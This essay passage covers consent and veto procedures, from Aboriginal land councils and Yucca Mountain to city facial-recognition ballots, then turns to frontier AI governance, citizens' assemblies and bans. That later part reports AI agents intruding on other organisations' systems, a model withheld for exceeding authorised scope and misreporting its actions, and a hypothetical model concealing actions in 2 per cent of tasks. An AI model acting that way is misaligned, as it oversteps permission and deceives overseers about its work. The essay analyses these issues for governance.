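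A veto slows decisions. Applications took 2.5 years on average from 2002 to 2012, according to the Central Land Council's *Supplementary Submission to the Joint Standing Committee* (2021). The council considers this timely. A software supplier probably would not, but a city ballot should take no more than a few months.

### How long a refusal lasts

Without a waiting period, the police could hold a ballot every year until they won one. Five years is reasonable for minerals, which will still be there afterwards, but software may improve a lot in that time. The city could block substantially the same system for two years and let the police try again sooner if they remove a feature that residents objected to.

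Residents should be able to change their minds too. In the Northern Territory, owners can ask their land council to get the five-year block lifted. The minister must first be satisfied that the owners' concern no longer applies, that the public interest requires a new application, and that the owners did not refuse in order to get more money.

This last condition discourages hold-outs, because owners who refuse consent in the hope of a higher price may have to wait five years for another offer. The law also forbids agreements that charge for consent to exploration, though owners can get compensation for damage. Secret payments connected with a licence are a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. A city should adopt a similar ban, since a camera supplier might otherwise offer money to the leaders of a campaign against its cameras.

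### How an override changes the bargain

A power to override refusals weakens the bargaining position of the people who can refuse, even if nobody uses it. In the earlier data centre example, the project is worth £10 million to the company and costs the villagers £6 million, so with a firm veto they can agree on a price between those figures. Suppose instead that both sides expect a minister to override a refusal half the time, without compensation. If the villagers refuse, they lose £3 million on average and the company gains £5 million on average. The villagers would therefore accept as little as £3 million for their consent, and the company would pay no more than £5 million. Since the data centre costs the villagers £6 million, any price in that range leaves them worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

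| Chance of an override | Price of consent if an override brings no compensation | Price of consent if it brings full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| None | £6 million to £10 million | £6 million to £10 million |
| 50% | £3 million to £5 million | £6 million to £8 million |
| 90% | £0.6 million to £1 million | £6 million to £6.4 million |

The law should therefore require full compensation after an override. This requirement protects the villagers' bargaining position, but money cannot replace an aquifer, so overrides should be even rarer when the harm is irreversible.

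Nevada's position was particularly weak because it had no nuclear reactors, while 31 other states did and had 62 votes in the Senate, as the advocacy group ILSR pointed out. Those states wanted to get rid of their waste, and their senators could vote to override the veto. Guinn had to explain the refusal, and *Statement of Reasons Supporting the Governor of Nevada's Notice of Disapproval* (Guinn, 2002) gives scientific and legal objections. Congress did not have to answer them. Its override, *Public Law 107–200* (U.S. Congress, 2002), approves the site in one sentence without giving a reason.

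Guinn refused to negotiate and told a rally that Yucca Mountain was "no bargaining chip", according to the Las Vegas Sun. Nevada might have got money for its consent, but a deal would have made it harder to keep fighting. The veto delayed the project by only about three and a half months. The Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, when Harry Reid of Nevada was the Senate's majority leader. Nevada's influence in Washington did more to stop the repository than its veto did.

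In Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site, voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further work on a repository in the 1990s, and the waste company left both. It later chose a site in Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, and the municipality agreed in 2020. The government had the power to override a municipality's refusal, but the company needed local cooperation for decades and could look elsewhere. Those two facts may have mattered more than the wording of the law.

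The Northern Territory's override is harder to use than Nevada's. The national government must declare that the national interest requires exploration, and either house of parliament can reject the declaration. If the declaration stands, the company must still negotiate terms with the land council, and an arbitrator sets them if the two can't agree. The owners therefore keep some influence over access, compensation and damage after they lose the right to refuse.

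The law could let two-thirds of the city council override a refusal of the cameras. Councillors would have to publish evidence of a serious public need, show that less intrusive policing would not meet it, and answer the residents' main objections. A court could check these findings. The override should last at most a year, because otherwise a single council decision could cancel the veto permanently.

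### When a veto blocks almost everything

Wind farms show why a legislature might want some way to override a local veto. In 2025, Swedish municipalities approved projects that could produce 0.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and stopped projects that could produce 12.5. According to Westander and Kaufmann, onshore wind power needs to grow by 5.4 terawatt-hours a year to match the average of the national energy agency's scenarios. Each refusal may be reasonable locally, but together they leave the country with less electricity than it may need.

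Payments might lead to more agreement. In September 2024 the government promised municipalities money equal to the property tax on wind farms. Their approval rate that year was 29 per cent before the promise and 50 per cent after. But the government did not pay in 2025, and municipalities then approved only three of 46 projects. This fits with municipalities wanting a share of the benefits, but the numbers are small and local politics may have changed for other reasons.

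Parliament has since passed a law that, from 1 July 2026, gives homeowners near turbines a share of the revenue, with more for those who live closer (Sveriges riksdag, *Vindkraft i kommuner*, 2026). The payments may reduce these homeowners' opposition, but councillors hold the veto and could still use it.

Swedes whose municipalities have approved some wind farms and refused others seem to value the veto. In national surveys from 2022 to 2025, Axelsson, Matti and Pakkala (2026) found that these residents were more opposed to abolishing it and more favourable to sharing revenue with neighbours.

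If refusals block too much, the legislature may remove the veto. In June 2026 Swedish municipalities lost their veto over uranium mining by the narrowest possible margin (Holmberg, 2026, *Kommunernas uranveto skrotas*). British Columbia's planned repeal also shows how vulnerable an ordinary law can be. An override that is hard but possible to use may help a veto survive, because the government can then approve the few projects it cannot do without and leave the rest to local people.

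### Who pays for advice, and what a court can order

In the Northern Territory, land councils employ their own lawyers and anthropologists. Much of their funding comes from a public account into which the government pays amounts equal to the royalties on Aboriginal land. A council can therefore advise owners to refuse a company's proposal without losing a fee from that company.

The city could charge every organisation that applies to use high-risk AI and pay the money into a similar fund for residents' experts. The experts would also need access to the software and its test results.

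The law must also specify what happens if the police skip the vote. Australian courts can examine whether a land council properly established that owners consented. The Federal Court of Australia (2018) partly upheld one such challenge. But when a land council approves a lease without proper consent, the lease generally remains valid unless the leaseholder obtained the approval by fraud. This protects leaseholders who relied on the council's approval, but it can leave owners with a project they never accepted.

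For software, the opposite rule is fairer. A public register would show whether residents had approved a system, so no supplier could claim to have been misled. If no vote was held, any resident should be able to ask a court to switch the system off at once, cancel the contract and order the police to delete the face data. The court should ignore the money already spent, because otherwise the police could strengthen their case by installing more cameras.

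### When new software needs new consent

AI systems keep changing after launch, so one approval cannot cover every later version. But if every update needed a vote, residents would soon stop voting and the police might put off security fixes. The law therefore has to define which changes require a new vote.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A security fix | The police record it publicly |
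| New model, same purpose | A better face-matching program | Independent tests, and a vote if errors exceed the approved limit for any group |
| New use | Looking for protesters as well as violent offenders | A new vote |
| New data | Adding driving licence photographs to the watchlist | A new vote |
| Much larger scale | Ten times as many names on the watchlist | A new vote |
| New place | Cameras in another district | A vote in that district |
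| New recipient | Sharing matches with immigration officials | A new vote |

Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. If the police set the program to accept weaker matches, they will find more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones. The approval should therefore limit results such as false alerts, as well as name the software version.

Testers should compare each version with the one residents approved, not with the previous version. Suppose residents accept one false alert for every 10,000 faces, and the cameras scan 100,000 faces a day, producing ten false alerts. If each update may add 10 per cent to the previous version's rate, ten updates can raise the number of false alerts to 10 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 26 a day, without a vote.

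The police should not decide whether their own change needs consent. Under a Northern Territory procedure, the land council reports exploration that departs from the plan the owners approved. The minister then has 90 days to decide whether the work has a significant impact that would have led the council to refuse consent. If so, the minister cancels the licence unless the national interest requires the work to continue.

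A city can protect residents better than that, because software changes are easier to reverse than drilling. The police could go back to the approved version while an independent examiner decides, within perhaps 30 days. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep the old version available. If that version had a dangerous security flaw, the police would have to switch the system off instead.

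### One vote or a licence that expires

If residents vote only once, the police can keep an approved system until someone proves that it has changed enough to need another vote. Residents may not notice such a change. If there were a 20 per cent chance each year of an important change that nobody outside the police detects, the chance of at least one would be about 49 per cent over three years and 89 per cent over ten. People may also change their minds while the software stays the same, for example after a series of wrongful arrests.

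An expiring licence puts the burden on the police. They have to apply for renewal, publish how many wanted people the system found and how many false matches it made, and switch it off if they don't get approval in time. An end date is not enough if the police can move it themselves, as British Transport Police did when they extended London's station pilot.

Expiry makes both kinds of voting error less serious. If too few people refuse a harmful system, residents get another chance in three years, and if they block a useful one, the police can propose it again after two. This is another reason to accept the fairly low minimum of 9,000 refusals.

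Frequent expiry costs money, though. If the cameras cost £600,000 to install, spreading that over the licence comes to £200,000 a year for a three-year licence but £60,000 for a ten-year one. Suppliers may charge more or decline to bid if they could lose the contract soon after installation. The police may also sign a ten-year contract under a three-year licence and then argue that cancelling it would cost too much, so the contract should end with the licence.

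A three-year licence is a sensible starting point for facial recognition, because the software changes quickly and the police can remove it. A system that takes longer to install might need a five-year one. To avoid unnecessary ballots, the council could renew a licence itself if independent tests showed that the police had kept to the conditions, unless 5 per cent of electors, or 3,000 people, petitioned for a vote. If the police had broken the conditions, they would need residents' approval again.

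## Deciding on frontier models when everyone is affected

Companies that develop frontier models usually decide for everyone affected whether to deploy them, because no electorate matches the people a model puts at risk and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence about it. A city, by contrast, can hold a vote on its cameras because it has a list of registered voters, can count the false matches and can switch the cameras off.

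### Where the earlier procedures break down

A hospital in Lyon, a bank in Lagos and a gang of hackers may all start using the same model within days of its release. Under the all-affected principle, nearly everyone could claim a part in the decision, but no authority is accountable to all of them. Even a US-wide referendum would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people. IHRB calls this a problem of structural legitimacy, because a few companies, and even fewer people within them, control systems whose effects cross borders.

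People also cannot give informed consent to a risk that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to find out whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, which is how reliably a model does what people intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on the tests. Villagers who doubt a company's figures on an aquifer can have their own hydrologist drill a well, but an expert acting for the public would need the company's permission to examine a frontier model, and might still be unable to measure the risk.

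A vote on release may also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies often run models internally without the usual safeguards, as reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

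| Decision | Who is exposed | What a later refusal can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Outsiders, if it escapes its test environment | End the training and delete the model |
| Use it inside the company | Outsiders whose systems it can reach | Switch it off |
| Offer it from the company's own servers | Users, and anyone they use it against | Withdraw it, though the harm already done remains |
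| Publish the weights | The same people | Stop new versions, but not the copies already downloaded |

A single vote cannot cover all four decisions. The case for requiring consent in advance is strongest for publishing a model's weights. A trial period, which works well for cameras, makes no sense for weights because anyone can copy them on the first day.

### Who can stop a release today

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that it held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according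 to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This was a real refusal, and it presumably cost OpenAI money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for it but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI seems to have acted alone. It chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result, so it could also have lowered the standard. In mid-November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well be safer, but the public had no more say in that release than in the earlier refusal.

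Governments have some power too. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. This power covers only the EU market, and the public cannot trigger it by voting. In the United States, President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes two sets of legislative proposals under discussion in December 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, wants legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, though some safety experts think a slowdown would still allow dangerous progress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until federal safeguards exist.

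Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

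If the plaintiffs won an injunction, the companies would have to obey it, which makes the lawsuit potentially stronger than any petition or poll. But the judge would decide whether the companies had broken California law. A court can find a dangerous practice lawful even if most people object to it, and its order would not bind a developer in China.

### What outside evaluators can do

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, similar to what employees have. Anthropic has since brought in six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations that let the company redact confidential information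 and ask for publication to be delayed.

This access can reveal problems that a company would rather keep quiet, and bad publicity may persuade it to delay a release, but evaluators cannot stop one. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as auditing AI systems on behalf of the companies that create those systems. Suppose they find that a model conceals what it did in 2 per cent of its tasks. If the company's own limit is 3 per cent, the model passes. The public might have wanted a limit of 0.1 per cent, but neither the public nor the evaluators have any part in choosing the limit.

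The public may not see enough evidence to judge the limit for itself either. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The secrecy may be justified, since publishing the details could make the race worse, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

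Cotra also worries about "verifying" and "auditing" because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised, but this does not establish that the model is safe or that anyone outside the company has accepted the remaining risk.

### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute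 has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

The ban would continue unless the public consented, so silence would not lift it. Scientists would also have to agree that the system was safe. Failing either condition would keep the ban in place, even if the other were met.

The statement does not define "strong", specify whose buy-in counts or name anyone to judge it. These choices could decide the result. If 55 per cent of the world's roughly 6 billion adults accepted superintelligence, about 2.7 billion would not. Requiring a majority in every country would give even the smallest country a veto, while a single worldwide vote could pass despite opposition from a whole continent.

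Polls cannot fill this gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. According to Hendrix, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults in five American polls from 2026 said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending partly on the wording. This is good evidence that many Americans are uneasy and that few want developers to speed up. But someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want the next version of ChatGPT, so a developer cannot learn from these polls whether people would refuse a particular model or what conditions would change their minds.

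American opinion is also a poor guide to world opinion. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. Companies should not treat popularity as consent either. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but those users agreed only to use a product. Many had little idea what its successors might do, and none of them could consent for people who don't use it.

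### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI. In their September 2026 essay, they note that the leaders of several AI companies say they want to slow down, and that more than 1,300 employees of such companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. But the race continues because the companies fear one another, and so do the American and Chinese governments.

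Landemore and Tang think the race to build frontier models is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma that many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, that hunter gets a small meal and the others go hungry. Everyone would prefer the stag, so hunters take the hare only if they fear that someone else will.

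The argument is easier to test with numbers. These are invented scores for one country, where a higher score is better.

| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This country races | 6 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country slows down, this country can expect 10*p* from slowing down, and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*, from racing. Slowing down is better if *p* is above 50 per cent. Each country will slow down once it trusts the other enough, so neither has to force the other.

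Landemore and Tang say that this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can do some of the verification, but a rival has little reason to trust them when the AI companies brought them in and set the limits they judge against. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity would not have to please any company or government.

The weak point is the 6 in the table, which is the payoff for racing while the other country slows down. Suppose a country thinks racing ahead alone is worth 12, because the leader will dominate the world economically and militarily. It can then expect 4 + 8*p* from racing, which is more than the 10*p* from slowing down, even if the other country is certain to slow down. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness can solve. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests a payoff closer to 12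 than 6. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead is temporary and might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but governments have to believe it before an assembly can help them trust one another. An assembly might persuade some voters, who could then press their governments, but that would take longer than verifying a promise.

Membership raises another difficulty. If organisers drew the assembly's 150 members in proportion to population, about 26 would come from China and six from the United States. This would be fair to the rest of the world, which has most of the people at risk and very little control over the models. But the two governments whose cooperation matters most would be taking advice from an assembly in which their citizens held 32 of the 150 seats. Chinese members also might not feel free to criticise their government.

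The idea has been around for some time. Patel and Wilson made a similar case in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) and reported that people were already setting up a global assembly, which would begin with climate change.

Because a worldwide process could take years, Landemore proposes three stages in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft statement within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

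The first stage is fast because the companies already reach about a billion people each, but it would put them in charge of summarising what the public thinks of them. Landemore admits that chatbot users are unrepresentative and that AI models tend to compress the diversity of human values. The companies' record is not encouraging either. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them. In some areas, this model gave less biased answers than the standard version. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles written by its own staff, with help from its AI models and some outside experts.

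### A citizens' track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for a more modest change. It wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international talks on AI, especially the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The campaign launched a white paper that month and sent recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

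According to the white paper summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless affected people have a meaningful part in it. The campaign wants governments to commit to public participation as a permanent part of the system instead of relying on occasional events.

This would be consultation, several steps removed from any actual release. A community assembly would advise a UN dialogue, which would advise governments, which might then regulate a company. But governments might agree to it because it would require so little of them. It could also record objections from places that no AI company has ever consulted, which would be useful to any body that later got stronger powers.

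### A veto over military AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that universities, funders and research repositories give protected committees the power to stop the transfer or deployment of AI for harmful military uses, while leaving researchers free to study what they like. This veto would not need a world electorate because it would sit inside the institutions that create and pass on AI.

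A committee could refuse an application only for reasons set in advance, such as a credible risk of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. It would decide collectively, applicants could appeal, and the rules would protect people from retaliation for refusing. Representatives of the communities at risk would have as much power as the technical experts. If a university wanted to license targeting software to a defence company, for example, people from the region where an army might use it could help block the licence. A university could adopt these rules without a treaty by changing its own contracts.

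Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews fail without veto power because responsibility is spread among many people, institutions that refuse lose money to those that don't, and paperwork replaces decisions. They illustrate the first problem with a formula. If *n* organisations share responsibility and each coordinates with the next with probability *α*, the enforceable share is *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup> ÷ *n*. With their default values of six organisations and a 95 per cent probability, the share is about 13 per cent. With a veto it is 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes that a veto works perfectly. The formula therefore illustrates the problem they see but gives no evidence that a veto would solve it.

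They also compare their veto to nuclear inspections. Inspectors can report a violation, but other states have to act on it, so the comparison shows how much a veto depends on enforcement. A university's refusal is more direct, since the defence company does not get the licence, but the company may still be able to buy something similar elsewhere or download a model with public weights.

Choosing the representatives would also be hard. A government at war with a community is unlikely to help it hold an election, and exiles or charities may not speak for the people who stayed. Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile actors could capture the committees, and that a veto could become another way to ease guilt without shifting power.

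### If one country refuses

The most common objection to a public veto is that development would move abroad. Suppose a country refuses a model from a developer that is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, and the rival carries on. The refusal delays a model that capable by six months. The delay is worthwhile if governments use it to fix security holes or negotiate a treaty. If they don't, the same risk arrives later, from a company the country's voters can't influence.

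A country can also protect its people from some harms by itself, for example by keeping a model out of its courts, schools and police stations. But it cannot keep out a cyberattack or an engineered disease, so a national veto does little more than delay the most serious dangers. Landemore and Tang propose working on both races at once, because fear of China is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules at home.

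### Changing minds and lost benefits

People often change their views on AI when they hear evidence or when a pollster changes the question. This is a good reason not to let one poll lift a ban, but a weaker argument against letting the public decide at all, because voters also change their minds about governments and election results still stand. A law could fix the question in advance and require approval in two votes a year apart. If opinion were evenly split and the two votes were independent, this would cut the chance of an accidental "yes" from 50 to 25 per cent. This caution makes sense for open weights, because a mistaken "yes" would be permanent.

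Refusing to deploy a model would also harm people. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, but might also cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. Delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody can now estimate the risk that precisely, so reasonable people will disagree about whether to wait. If a rival releases a similar model anyway, the delay may lead to deaths without reducing the risk of disaster.

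The Future of Life Institute replies that its ban would cover superintelligence and leave developers free to build AI tools that solve important problems. If such tools can provide most of the medical benefits, people would give up much less under the ban. If they can't, patients have a strong claim to be part of the decision, especially in countries with few doctors. An American ban would affect these patients without their having a say, whereas a global assembly could include them.

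### Whether an assembly could stop anything

An assembly that cannot enforce its conclusions is only a consultation, and Landemore largely concedes that her three-stage process could not enforce its result. The result would be binding only in the sense that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but campaigners and governments could cite it for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable deals on chips and computing power. She admits that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day.

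The threat to withhold chips could seriously constrain developers, who need huge numbers of them. But governments and chip companies would have to carry it out, and the United States is unlikely to cut off its own developers because an assembly objected. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and proposes assemblies with the authority to set binding goals and limits, but a government would still have to give them that authority.

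An assembly could set limits before a particular model exists. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests this for emergencies, when officials have to act fast but can follow limits that citizens have already set. An assembly could later review whether they did. For a frontier model, the assembly might decide how often a model may exceed its instructions or conceal its actions, and which abilities should rule out publishing the weights. A legislature would turn those limits into law, and evaluators the companies did not choose would test each model against them. A company could not release a model that failed.

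This would replace a company's limits with ones the public had helped to set, without requiring 6 billion people to vote on every update. Each country could begin with the developers on its own territory. However, the limits would be only as reliable as the tests, and the legislature could relax them as soon as they blocked a model it badly wanted.
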